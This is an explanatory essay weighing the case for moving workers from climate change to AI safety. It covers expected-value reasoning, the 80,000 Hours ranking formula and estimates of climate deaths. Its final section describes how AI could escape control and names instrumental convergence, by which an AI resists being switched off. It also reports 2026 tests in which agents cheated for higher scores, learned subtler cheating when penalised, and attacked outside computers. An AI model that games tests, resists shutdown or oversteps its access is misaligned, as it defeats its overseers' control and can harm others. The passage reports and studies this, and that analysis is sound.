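# The case for moving talent from climate change to AI safety, and the assumptions it depends on

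## What the argument says and how it is calculated

The case for moving talent from climate change to AI safety is the argument that one more person working on AI safety saves more lives in expectation than one more person working on climate change, and that some people who work on climate change, or plan to, should therefore work on AI safety instead. Most of its proponents belong to effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or working time. AI safety here means technical research, policy and institution-building to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophe. Climate work means research, technology, policy and advocacy to limit warming or its harm.

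In September 2026 the comparison became a public dispute. Chico Harlan asked in The New York Times whether AI had overtaken climate change as a threat to humanity. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on the risk of human extinction, told him that he considers AI a greater danger to humanity's survival than climate change. A week earlier, Leah Stokes, a professor of environmental policy at the University of California, Santa Barbara, had written that AI was taking up everyone's attention. She argued that climate change is already killing people, citing that summer's heatwaves in Europe, while an AI catastrophe is still hypothetical.

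The exchange came during a wave of warnings about AI. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, date the wave to early September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic over safety concerns. They think the warnings are spurious and that the reckless expansion of the AI industry is a bigger threat than any machine uprising. Columnists took both sides. The Spectator Australia published *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026) on 4 September, and later that month Bhattacharya and Bera argued in *Our house is on fire*, a climate newsletter, that climate change is the greater threat.

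Ord and Stokes could both be right, because he is talking about which danger is more likely to end humanity and she is talking about which one is killing people now. Neither remark is enough to determine where an extra worker would do more good.

### Three claims that people confuse

Much of the quarrel comes from running together claims that need different evidence:

- AI is a bigger threat than climate change.
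- An extra worker does more good on AI safety than on climate change.
- A given climate worker should switch to AI safety.

A problem can be an enormous threat and still be a poor choice for an extra worker. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, gives the example of ageing in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Almost two thirds of the world's ill health results from ageing in some way, and only a tiny number of institutes work on preventing its causes. But many scientists believe those causes are very hard to do anything about, which counts heavily against working on them now. Someone could agree with Ord about AI and still argue against working on AI safety now for the same reason.

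An extra worker may do more good on a smaller threat that almost nobody works on than on a larger one that many people already work on. A reader who agrees with Stokes about the danger could therefore still accept that the next graduate should go into AI safety.

A general advantage for AI safety does not carry over to every individual. The relevant measure for a particular person is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if that person takes a job and what would have happened otherwise. An engineer with twenty years in grid storage may be hard to replace there and of little use in a machine-learning laboratory. 80,000 Hours says that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median, and that someone who finds a field totally demotivating will achieve almost nothing in it.

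### The premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. People who choose their work in order to help others have reason to choose the work that saves more lives in expectation.
2. The number of lives an extra worker saves depends on how many lives the problem threatens, how readily extra effort reduces it, and how many people work on it already.
3. Advanced AI threatens more lives in expectation than climate change does.
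4. Far fewer people work on AI safety than on climate change.
5. AI safety may be the harder problem to make progress on, but not by enough to cancel the advantages in premises 3 and 4.
6. So an extra worker who is equally suited to both fields saves more lives in expectation on AI safety.
7. Some people who work on climate change, or are about to, could do AI safety work well enough to keep much of that advantage, and the climate would lose less by their going than AI safety would gain.
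8. So some of those people should move.

The argument depends less on premise 3, because the conclusion at 6 can hold even if climate change threatens more lives, provided the gap in numbers at premise 4 is wide enough. It depends more on premise 5, because nobody can look up how much of the AI problem an extra thousand researchers would solve.

Different people defend different parts of the argument. Ord's statement to Harlan supports premise 3, at least for extinction. *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (Chatonsky, 2026) gives a popular version of premise 4. It contrasts forty years of institution-building on climate, from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to the Paris Agreement, with a response to AI that Chatonsky regards as barely serious. The argument uses Todd's general method, which is to look for problems that are big, solvable and neglected. In *A 15-year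 search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd describes how he and 80,000 Hours started with global health and, using this method, came to recommend work on pandemics before COVID-19 and on AI before ChatGPT.

80,000 Hours writes in *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more*, a post from October 2024, that many people, especially those starting out, can probably do even more good on other problems. It adds that it is not telling people who already work on climate change to change careers. Premises 7 and 8 therefore go further than the argument's best-known source. The organisation's profile of the problem, *Climate change*, gives premise 7 some support. It reports that many people underestimate how well they could work on an unfamiliar issue after a bit of training. That is an impression from giving career advice, and the profile also mentions people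 who are better suited to climate change than to anything else.

### Expected value

The number of lives a project saves "in expectation" is the number it would save in each possible outcome, multiplied by the probability of that outcome and added up across all outcomes. Suppose a vaccination drive is certain to save 100 people, while a research programme has a 1% chance of saving 50,000 and will otherwise save nobody. The expected value of the research is 0.01 × 50,000 = 500 lives, five times that of the vaccination drive, even though the research has a 99% chance of saving nobody. 80,000 Hours scores problems this way, counting a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certain 10% reduction in it. The organisation concedes that a risk-averse person might not value the two equally, but treats the rule as a good approximation.

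For anyone who counts this way, Stokes's observation that the danger from AI is hypothetical is a reason to multiply the deaths from AI by a probability below one, rather than leave them out. A low enough probability would still make premise 3 false, and someone who objects to gambling with lives on long odds could reject premise 1.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Premise 2 summarizes a framework that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving created. 80,000 Hours developed it further with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. The framework has three parts.

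Scale is how much good solving the problem would do, which this argument measures in lives saved. Tractability is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is how few people and how little money the problem already has. 80,000 Hours calls tractability "solvability", and an earlier version of its framework scored it qualitatively. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* announced a switch to estimating what share of the problem doubling the resources would solve. That share might be 10% to 100% for a problem where progress is easy, and 1% for one where progress is slow.

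Written as ratios, the three multiply to give the quantity that a person choosing a career wants to know:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra worker}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{share solved}} \times \frac{\text{share solved}}{\text{\% increase in workers}} \times \frac{\text{\% increase in workers}}{\text{extra worker}}$$

The ratios on the right are scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The two sides are always equal because "share solved" and "% increase in workers" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel. Splitting the product this way helps because each ratio is easier to estimate than the whole. Neglectedness can be calculated directly from the size of the field. One more person increases a field of 1,000 by 0.1% and a field of 100,000 by 0.001%.

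Turning this identity into a usable formula requires an assumption about how progress slows as more people join a field. 80,000 Hours expects diminishing returns because people take the best opportunities first, and it thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically. Each doubling of the workforce would then solve the same additional share of the problem, so going from 100 workers to 200 would achieve as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000.

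Let *N* be the number of people already working on a problem, *S* the lives at stake in the whole of it, and *T* the share that a doubling of *N* would solve. The share solved by *N* workers is then

$$f(N) = T\log_2 N + \text{constant},$$

because doubling *N* adds exactly *T*. One more worker saves *S* times the slope of this curve:

$$S \cdot f'(N) = \frac{S\,T}{N \ln 2} \approx 1.44 \times \frac{S\,T}{N}.$$

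The factor of 1.44 is the same for every problem, so it cancels when two problems are compared. This leaves *ST/N*, which is scale times tractability, divided by the number of people already at work. *ST/N* is also the average number of lives saved per newcomer if the workforce doubled. The earliest newcomers would save somewhat more lives than that average, and the last ones somewhat fewer.

Two invented problems illustrate the formula. A lung disease threatens 10 million lives and has 100,000 people working on it. A parasite threatens 50 million lives and has only 1,000 people working on it, but is much harder to make progress on.

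| | Lung disease | Parasite |
|---|---|---|
| Lives at stake (*S*) | 10 million | 50 million |
| Share solved by doubling the workforce (*T*) | 10% | 1% |
| People already working (*N*) | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Lives saved per extra worker (*ST/N*) | 10 | 500 |

The parasite scores 5 times higher on scale and 100 times higher on neglectedness, but 10 times lower on tractability, so an extra worker does 50 times as much good on it as on the other problem. This advantage would disappear if doubling the parasite's workforce solved only 0.02% of the problem instead of 1%, and outsiders may find it very hard to tell which figure is right.

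The parasite's advantage also shrinks as workers move to it, because it becomes less neglected and the lung disease becomes more so. Eventually an extra worker would do as much good in either place. With these numbers, that happens when about a third of the 101,000 workers are on the parasite, so two thirds should stay with the lung disease even though the parasite began as the better choice by a factor of 50. This is why the argument concludes only that *some* people should move, and why a ratio calculated for the next worker doesn't apply to a whole profession.

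### How far to trust the formula

Returns cannot be logarithmic at every value of *N*. As *N* approaches zero, the formula implies that the value of an extra worker becomes infinite, and after enough doublings it implies that people have solved more than 100% of the problem. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns might even increase in very small fields, though it doubts this. It also thinks neglect is a good sign only when others are neglecting the problem for bad reasons. If funders stay away because they looked and found nothing useful to fund, a small *N* is not a reason to choose the problem, and an honest estimate of *T* would also be small.

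The comparison also depends on how broadly each problem is defined. Narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. Malaria, for example, looks more pressing than global health because it is a particularly promising part of global health. "AI safety" is a fairly narrow label, while "climate change" covers everything from solar factories to sea walls. The 80,000 Hours climate profile lists less crowded areas within the field, such as research on how climate change interacts with other catastrophic risks. An extra worker in one of these areas might do much more good than the average for the field.

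In practice 80,000 Hours works with scores rather than raw numbers. Every two points stand for a factor of ten, so it can add the scores for scale, neglectedness and solvability instead of multiplying the quantities. If two problems differ by four points or more, a hundredfold, the organisation is reasonably confident that one beats the other; three points or fewer is closer to a toss-up. Some problems score 10,000 times higher than others, but the staff do not believe those gaps are real, partly because so large a score may just be a mistake and partly because work that seems unimportant now can turn out to be useful. Personal fit is scored separately, from 0 to 4, so the difference between being badly and exceptionally suited to a field is also a factor of 100. In the invented example, that difference would be more than enough reason for a gifted lung researcher not to work on the parasite.

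### What 80,000 Hours concludes about climate change

The 2022 version of the 80,000 Hours profile calls climate change "recommended", meaning that work on it is among the best ways the organisation knows of to improve the long-term future but, other things equal, is less pressing than its highest priorities. Climate change scores well on tractability, because emissions are a clear measure of success and there is long experience of what reduces them, but badly on neglectedness. On scale, the profile says that climate change would be hugely destructive but very unlikely to cause human extinction. Extinction weighs heavily in the ranking because the profile takes a longtermist view, which treats effects on the far future as a key moral priority. The ranking is therefore not based simply on lives saved among people alive today, and a reader who wants that count has to run the formula again with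 a different *S*.

The verdict also depends on the words "on the margin", because 80,000 Hours asks what one more person should do, given how the rest of society already spends its resources. It can therefore hold that the world should spend more on climate change and also that most of its own readers should work on something else. Much of the world's money and labour goes to things less useful than either cause, so more of it should go to climate change even if one more person would do more good elsewhere.

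Climate change has never been at the top of 80,000 Hours' list, but its ranking has changed. The profile that the organisation published in April 2016 dealt with the extreme risks of warming. It gave the problem 2 points out of 12 for neglectedness and 4 out of 8 for solvability. On the organisation's present scale, a 4 for solvability means that doubling the effort would solve 1% of the problem. Even the low neglectedness score was generous, because the profile estimated worldwide spending at $100 billion to $1,000 billion a year and then counted only a tenth of it. The reasons given were that much of the money would have been spent anyway, did not focus on extreme risks, or went to the wrong things. On the organisation's scale, this adjustment made an extra worker look ten times as valuable.

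AI has ranked first since that year. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, 80,000 Hours at that time classed AI, promoting effective altruism and research on priorities as "recommended", and all its other problems as "sometimes recommended". It rated AI over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, which came last. It substantially revised its climate change profile in May 2020 and again in 2022, by which time climate change had risen to "recommended".

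In October 2024, 80,000 Hours moved climate change from its most pressing problems to a group of "other pressing problems", alongside global health. Two of its reasons correspond to terms in the formula. Annual climate finance had nearly doubled since the estimate in the 2022 profile, to $1.265 trillion, so *N* was larger. *S* was smaller because expected warming by 2100 had fallen from about 3.9°C under the policies in force in 2014 to about 2.7°C under those in force ten years later. Climate change was therefore ranked lower partly because climate workers had succeeded. The post also cites an argument about timing from Johannes Ackva, a grantmaker who works on climate. Much of the policy and technology that will determine emissions could be settled within 10 to 15 years, and people tend to be most effective after a decade or more in a field, so newcomers may reach that point too late to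 have much influence.

These rankings depend on people's judgment as well as the formula. *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the organisation as saying that it regularly surveys specialists and general advisers who share its values, and assigns one member of staff to gather opinions and settle the institutional position. Surveying people who share its values is reasonable for an organisation that wants to act on them, but it makes the list weak evidence for anyone who doesn't hold those values.

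In June 2025 a single ranking with more entries on AI replaced the separate groups. When Small Wars Journal (2026) reprinted the list in January 2026, power-seeking AI systems were first and climate change was ninth of nine. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) describes even the lower entries as hugely more pressing than the problems most people work on. The same post calls the focus on AI "a significant bet". The staff write that AI development might plateau, or its risks might be lower than they think, in which case other problems on the list, such as factory farming and global health, could be the better choice.

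## How many deaths climate change is expected to cause

Researchers estimate the lives at stake in climate change, the *S* of the formula, by projecting warming from emissions and then deaths from warming. They broadly agree on how much warming to expect, but their estimates of the resulting deaths range from about nine million this century to a billion, largely because they count different causes of death.

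### From emissions to warming

In 2025 the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, almost the same as in 2024. Most of this was carbon dioxide, much of which stays in the air for centuries, so warming depends on the total emitted over time. Another five years at the current rate would add about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and raise peak warming by about 0.1°C.

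In its latest Emissions Gap Report, published in October 2026, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) projects that current policies would warm the world by 2.8°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100, and by more after that (Mail & Guardian, *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target*, 2026). Warming would reach 2.6°C if countries carried out their latest climate pledges, and about 2.1°C if they also met their net-zero targets. The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C.

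When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, projections of warming by 2100 were 3–3.5°C, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected 2.8°C under current policies, down from 3.1°C the year before. That projection did not fall again in 2026, and the one that assumes countries keep their pledges rose from 2.3–2.5°C to 2.6°C. Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the 2026 report, blamed the formal withdrawal of the United States from the Paris Agreement and upward revisions of past emissions, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*.

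Warming could be much higher than a central projection of 2.8°C. The Polish news site GeekWeek, in *ONZ bije na alarm. Ziemia osiągnie punkt bez powrotu w tym stuleciu* (2026), reports a 10% risk of more than 3.4°C. Deaths rise faster than temperature, so the hotter outcomes add disproportionately to the expected death toll.

### Deaths now and by mid-century

The Lancet Countdown, an international group that tracks the effects of climate change on health, estimates that heat was associated with 540,800 deaths a year between 2016 and 2023, and attributes 68% of them, about 369,900 a year, to human-caused climate change. In 2023 the total reached a record 710,000, of which it attributes 71.5% to climate change. The Mail & Guardian's *Climate change puts SA's young and old at greater risk* (2026) reports these figures from the group's tenth annual assessment. They cover only deaths from heat,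 and they support Stokes's claim that climate change is already killing people.

The most widely quoted figure for the coming decades is from the World Health Organization (WHO), which expects climate change to cause about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050. Nepal's Ministry of Health and Population breaks this down into 95,000 deaths from childhood undernutrition, 60,000 from malaria, 48,000 from diarrhoea and 38,000 from heat among elderly people. The WHO counted only some of the ways climate change harms health, and assumed that economies would keep growing and health care would keep improving.

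The WHO estimate dates from 2014, although the United Nations' *Health FastFacts* (2025) still used it in December 2025. Its figure for heat deaths now looks far too low. The Lancet Countdown's figure for recent years is almost ten times what the WHO expected for the 2030s and 2040s, though the Countdown includes younger people and does not assume future adaptation. Combining the WHO's figures for hunger, malaria and diarrhoea with the Countdown's figure for heat gives about 570,000 deaths a year, excluding storms, floods and wars.

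The Lancet Countdown's heat figure also leaves out deaths that warming prevents. Cold kills people, mostly through heart and lung disease, and milder winters prevent some of these deaths. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much climate change has raised the total number of deaths from temperature.

### The mortality cost of carbon

*The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, 2021) introduced a measure of the number of extra deaths between 2020 and 2100 from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide in 2020. Bressler added an equation for deaths to DICE, a standard economic model that links economic output, emissions and temperature. To fit that equation, he surveyed 100 studies and chose the three that came closest to covering the whole world while allowing for adaptation.

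In simplified notation, the mortality cost of carbon (MCC) is

$$\text{MCC} = \sum_{t=2020}^{2100} \delta'(T_t) \times \frac{\partial T_t}{\partial E_{2020}} \times L_t d_t.$$

The function δ(*T*) is the percentage by which warming of *T* degrees raises the death rate, and its slope, δ′, is the rate at which that percentage rises with further warming. The middle term is how much an extra tonne emitted in 2020 warms the planet in year *t*. The last term is the number of people who would have died that year anyway, calculated as the population multiplied by its normal death rate.

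Most of the result comes from how steeply deaths rise with temperature. In Bressler's central estimate, warming causes around 100,000 deaths a year below 2°C, but more than four million a year at 4°C. An extra million tonnes emitted in 2020 would kill about five people in the late 2040s and 40 in the last five years of the century. By the end of the century it would have killed 226 people in total, or one for every 4,434 tonnes, which is about what three and a half average Americans emit over their lifetimes.

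The figure newspapers often repeat, one death per 4,434 tonnes of CO2, assumes 4.1°C of warming by 2100, much more than UNEP now expects. Bressler also modelled a path on which warming stops at 2.4°C. On that path there is one death per 9,318 tonnes, and total deaths by 2100 fall from 83 million to 9 million. Current policies lead to warming between the two paths, closer to the cooler one. A straight line between his totals gives about 26 million deaths at 2.8°C. Since deaths rise faster at higher temperatures, the model's estimate should be somewhat lower, between 9 and 26 million.

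The uncertainty is larger than the difference between the paths. On the 4.1°C path, Bressler's high estimate is three times his central one, and his low estimate is negative, meaning that an extra tonne would save lives on balance. He counts only deaths from temperature. He leaves out war, infectious disease, food shortages and floods because he found too few usable projections of them, so he thinks his figures are probably too low. He also excludes the lives that cleaner air would save if people burned less fossil fuel. Warming doesn't cause deaths from air pollution, but a comparison between careers should still count preventing them as a benefit of climate work, because a worker who helps to close a coal plant prevents both kinds of death.

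### Heat, cold and adaptation

One of Bressler's three sources was an early version of the Climate Impact Lab's *Valuing the global mortality consequences of climate change*, by Tamma Carleton and colleagues. Using death records from 40 countries, they estimated that unusually hot and cold days both raise death rates, especially among older people. The effect is smaller in richer places, where people can afford heating and air conditioning, and hot days raise death rates less where people are used to heat. Carleton and colleagues used these patterns to project deaths in 24,378 regions, including those without usable records.

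Their estimates for a high-emissions world in 2100 depend heavily on adaptation. If people responded to heat as they do today, climate change would add about 221 deaths a year per 100,000 people. Allowing for rising incomes lowers this to 104, and also allowing for people getting used to a hotter climate lowers it to 73. In a world of 10 billion people, that would be over seven million deaths a year. With moderate emissions, the burden is more than four fifths lower.

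These are net figures, which combine fewer deaths in cold, mostly rich places, where winters become milder, with many more deaths in hot, poor places. The estimated cost of these deaths also depends on how lives are valued. Carleton and colleagues' main estimate is about $38 per tonne of carbon dioxide, counting years of life lost and giving more weight to lives in richer regions. Bressler notes that their estimate rises to $149 when they value every life equally. The argument for AI safety uses a count of lives saved, which corresponds to the equal valuation.

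### One death per thousand tonnes

Pearce and Parncutt's *Quantifying Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions in Human Deaths to Guide Energy Policy* (2023) gives the highest of the well-known estimates, one future death for every 1,000 tonnes of carbon burned. The figure comes from dividing a trillion tonnes of carbon, enough to warm the planet by about 2°C, by the roughly one billion deaths the paper attributes to that warming.

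The rule is stated in tonnes of carbon, and Bressler's figure in tonnes of carbon dioxide. Burning a tonne of carbon produces 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the rule is equivalent to one death per 3,670 tonnes of carbon dioxide, close to Bressler's 4,434. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two figures are calculated differently. Bressler estimates how many deaths one additional tonne would cause by 2100 if the world gets very hot. Pearce and Parncutt divide a billion deaths evenly among all the tonnes of carbon people have burned or will burn up to 2°C of warming. At about that level of warming, Bressler's model produces roughly a hundredth as many deaths.

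Pearce and Parncutt include far more causes of death and cover a longer period. Parncutt first proposed the rule in *The Human Cost of Anthropogenic Global Warming* (2019), where he argued that shortages of food and water would worsen hunger, disease, violence and migration. In *A billion deaths from global warming?* (2023), his summary of the joint paper, he describes the deaths as spread over roughly a century.

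The estimate of a billion deaths, though, is mostly a judgment about what is plausible. Pearce and Parncutt defend it as 10% of a future population of 10 billion, or 10 million deaths a year for a century, and they put the present toll at probably about a million a year. Pearce has said that the true rate probably lies between a tenth of a death and ten deaths per 1,000 tonnes, which would mean between 100 million and 10 billion deaths. The rule is a useful reminder of how much the narrower estimates omit, but it is too rough to replace them.

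| Source | Causes counted | Conditions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet Countdown | Heat | 2016–2023 | 369,900 a year |
| WHO | Undernutrition, malaria, diarrhoea, heat | 2030–2050 | 250,000 a year |
| Bressler | Temperature | 2.4°C by 2100 | 9 million by 2100 |
| Bressler | Temperature | 4.1°C by 2100 | 83 million by 2100 |
| Climate Impact Lab | Heat and cold, after adaptation | High emissions, in 2100 | 73 a year per 100,000 people |
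| Pearce and Parncutt | All, including hunger and violence | 2°C | About a billion over a century |

Combining two of these estimates gives a rough total for current policies. If the WHO's 203,000 deaths a year from hunger, malaria and diarrhoea continued until 2100, they would add about 15 million to the 9 to 26 million deaths from temperature, for a total of 24 to 41 million this century. This excludes deaths from floods, storms, wars and any sudden change in the climate. Tens of millions is therefore a reasonable central figure, though someone who gives more weight to the excluded causes could defend 100 million or more.

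### Whether warming could kill everyone directly

In all these estimates, most of humanity survives. Extinction would mean more than 8 billion deaths, so even a small chance of it could matter in an expected value calculation. To look for that chance, 80,000 Hours started with the highest estimate it found of recoverable fossil fuel, 2,860 billion tonnes of carbon. Burning all of it would warm the planet by about 7°C, with a one in six chance of more than 9°C by 2100. A disputed study also suggests that at very high concentrations of carbon dioxide, the clouds that shade the oceans could break up, adding another 8°C of warming. On this basis, 80,000 Hours treats 13°C of warming as about the worst that could happen too quickly for people to adapt.

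At 13°C of warming, people could not work outdoors for most of the year in the tropics, or for about half the year in regions that are now temperate, but a large part of the Earth's land would still be habitable. If the polar ice caps melted completely, the sea would rise by about 80 metres and flood fifty of the world's major cities, but most land would stay dry, and the melting would take centuries. Tokyo coped with the equivalent of a four-metre rise in the twentieth century, when the ground beneath it sank.

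Agriculture is the most worrying of these routes. More than 10°C of warming would probably destroy farming in India and places with a similar climate, but farming would continue in cooler regions. One expert told 80,000 Hours that 13°C of warming would probably cause hundreds of millions of deaths from drought and failed harvests. 80,000 Hours estimates that the chance of warming extreme enough to directly cause human extinction is less than one in a million.

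John Halstead reached a similar conclusion in *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022), though with less extreme odds. He built several models of climate change directly causing human extinction and struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000.

The case against climate change causing human extinction is strong because every habitable region would have to become uninhabitable, and no known physical mechanism would cause that. The case is weaker for unknown mechanisms. 80,000 Hours relies on the IPCC's view that errors in the evidence are unlikely to all be in the same direction, so bad and good surprises should roughly cancel out. It admits that this reasoning is less reliable at emissions far above those the IPCC studied, which are the levels that matter for extinction risk.

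### "Climate Endgame" and tipping points

"Climate Endgame", a paper by Luke Kemp and ten co-authors published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2022, challenged this confidence. They argued that scientists have studied the worst outcomes too little to dismiss them, and that there is little research on warming above 3°C relative to its likelihood. Climate change has played a part in earlier mass extinctions and in the fall of some past societies. It could also set off other disasters, such as wars, or leave the world too weak to recover from one. They found that, with high emissions and high population growth, about two billion people could live in areas with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with about 30 million today.

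Kemp and his co-authors proposed a research programme on how climate change might cause mass death through famine, extreme weather, conflict and disease, but they did not estimate the probability of extinction. Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that researchers already rely too heavily on scenarios with implausibly high emissions. Many studies do assume emissions that now look very unlikely, but the climate could also respond more strongly than expected to plausible emissions, which is one reason a 10% chance of more than 3.4°C of warming remains.

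Research on tipping points has since suggested that large, irreversible changes are closer than they had seemed. A tipping point is a level of warming beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself. In September 2022, David Armstrong McKay and colleagues concluded in *Science* that several of these changes, including the collapse of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, become likely between 1.5°C and 2°C of warming. In October 2025, the *Global Tipping Points Report*, by 160 scientists, concluded that warm-water coral reefs are already passing their tipping point.

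Scientists disagree more about whether the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries heat to northern Europe, could collapse. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated from sea-surface temperatures that it could do so around the middle of this century. Jonathan Baker and colleagues (2025) tested 34 climate models under extreme conditions and found that the circulation weakened in all of them but did not stop completely.

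These findings raise the expected death toll more than they raise the chance of extinction. Ice sheets take centuries or longer to melt, and 80,000 Hours already allowed for the loss of all polar ice. A collapse of the Atlantic circulation would disrupt rainfall and harvests across several continents within decades. It could kill many millions of people without coming close to killing everyone, and Bressler's model does not include it.

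### War and state failure

Most people who take the risk of extinction from climate change seriously think climate change would cause it indirectly. Drought, crop failure and rising seas could drive hundreds of millions of people from their homes, weaken governments and make countries less willing to cooperate. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Kashmir, where water shortages might increase the risk of war between India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons. A government might also try to cool the planet on its own, for instance by reflecting sunlight, and its neighbours might blame it for their droughts.

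80,000 Hours guesses that these indirect effects add about 1 in 10,000 to the risk of extinction. Halstead's best guess is about 1 in 100,000, and he finds it hard to get the estimate above 1 in 1,000. Ord, in *The Precipice*, puts the existential risk from climate change over the next century at about 1 in 1,000, although his figure also includes a permanent collapse that people survive.

Sceptics put the risk of human extinction from climate change low because several things would all have to happen. Suppose climate change raises the chance of a war between great powers this century by one percentage point, one in ten such wars becomes an all-out nuclear or biological war, and one in ten of those kills everyone. The added risk of extinction is then 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. These numbers are invented, but to reach 1 in 100, climate change would have to raise the chance of a great-power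 war from almost zero to almost certain, or such a war would have to be far more likely to kill everyone.

Evidence on past conflicts also suggests that climate has a limited effect. Katharine Mach and colleagues (2019) questioned eleven experts on climate and conflict, who estimated that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the previous century. They considered poverty and weak states much more important. But they expected climate's influence to grow with further warming. Civil wars in poor countries are also weak evidence of how nuclear powers would act in a world 3°C or 4°C warmer.

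The 80,000 Hours estimate is no better supported. The organization's staff put the risk of direct extinction at one in a million, then guessed from that figure that the indirect risk was at most a few orders of magnitude higher. The indirect risk needs its own estimate, because the chance that drought contributes to a nuclear war does not depend on whether the planet could become too hot to live on.

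The disagreement over extinction risk matters less than it seems when counting expected deaths among people alive today. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people is 800,000 expected deaths, and a 1 in 1,000 chance is 8 million. Both are smaller than the tens of millions expected from heat, hunger and disease. War could add more by killing hundreds of millions without causing extinction. 80,000 Hours thinks a climate death toll above a billion is extremely unlikely even in the worst 1% of scenarios. Pearce and Parncutt, by contrast, think 2°C of warming would likely kill a billion people.

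### Bill Gates's essay and the replies

Bill Gates brought much of this dispute to a wider public in October 2025, shortly before the UN climate summit in Brazil, with "Three tough truths about climate". He wrote that climate change would have serious consequences, above all for people in the poorest countries, but would not end civilisation. He argued that temperature is a poor measure of progress, that governments should judge climate spending by how much it improves lives, and that health and prosperity are the best protection against a hotter climate. He told reporters that he would accept an extra 0.1°C of warming in exchange for eradicating malaria.

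Several climate scientists objected to Gates's essay. Michael Mann, of the University of Pennsylvania, said that Gates had things backwards, because nothing threatens developing countries more than the climate crisis. Michael Oppenheimer, of Princeton, called the choice between fighting poverty and cutting emissions a false one, and warned that opponents of climate policy would misuse the essay. Within days, President Trump cited it as proof that Gates had been wrong about climate change. Kristie Ebi, a public health scientist and one of Kemp's co-authors, agreed that climate negotiations should focus on health and well-being, but criticised Gates for assuming that only technology would change.

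These critics disagreed with Gates mainly about how safely poor countries can count on growing richer, and few of them defended the idea that warming will wipe out humanity. His essay drew on work by the Climate Impact Lab, which found that expected economic growth in low-income countries would cut projected climate deaths by more than half. That reduction depends on the growth happening, and warming is already hindering it. The Lancet Countdown estimates that in 2025 Africa lost potential income worth 3.2% of its GDP because it was too hot to work, compared with 0.2% in Europe.

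## How likely AI is to cause mass death or extinction

Estimates of deaths from climate change can start from records of past heat deaths, but no AI catastrophe has happened, so there are no comparable records for AI. The *S* for AI is instead a judged probability of catastrophe multiplied by the number of people who would die. Published probabilities range from about one in a thousand to near certainty, and many of them are not probabilities of death.

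### How an AI catastrophe could happen

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes the two routes that experts worry about. People could use a very capable AI to do enormous harm, for instance by making a biological weapon, or people could lose control of the AI itself. Misuse requires only a capable system and someone who wants to kill. Loss of control requires a longer chain of events:

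1. Companies build AI systems that outperform people at almost everything, including AI research.
2. Training gives some of these systems goals that differ from what their developers intended.
3. The systems act on those goals, and people fail to notice or to stop them in time.
4. Many people die, or everyone does, during the loss of control or after it.

The argument for the second step starts with how companies train AI. Developers have a system attempt tasks, score the results and adjust it so that whatever earned a high score becomes more likely, rather than writing goals into it directly. This can lead to a problem that the computer scientist Stuart Russell described as getting exactly what you ask for, not what you want. If a system can earn a high score by cheating, training makes it more likely to cheat.

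A system with the wrong goal can be dangerous without being hostile to people. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, and a system can't achieve its goal if someone switches it off. A good enough planner might therefore resist human control whatever its goal. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence.

Paul Christiano has recently made the most prominent case that this could happen soon. He co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that made chatbots usable, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), the text of the Hinton Lectures he gave in Toronto in November, he says there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and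 even the US president can't stop them.

The first step has the most evidence behind it. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that Christiano, in his second lecture, cited a test of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. The share that AI systems did acceptably rose from under 2% to about 40% in a year. He also said that AI advanced mathematics more in October 2026 than in the previous decade. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he thinks AI research could go the same way because, although it is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power, companies are putting far more money and attention into automating it.

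The evidence for the second step is real but partial, because it shows AI agents cheating for better scores, which is some way from wanting to overthrow a government. During 2026, agents under test cheated to raise their scores, and some attacked outside computers in the process. Christiano says that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He also says that in the most serious incident the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

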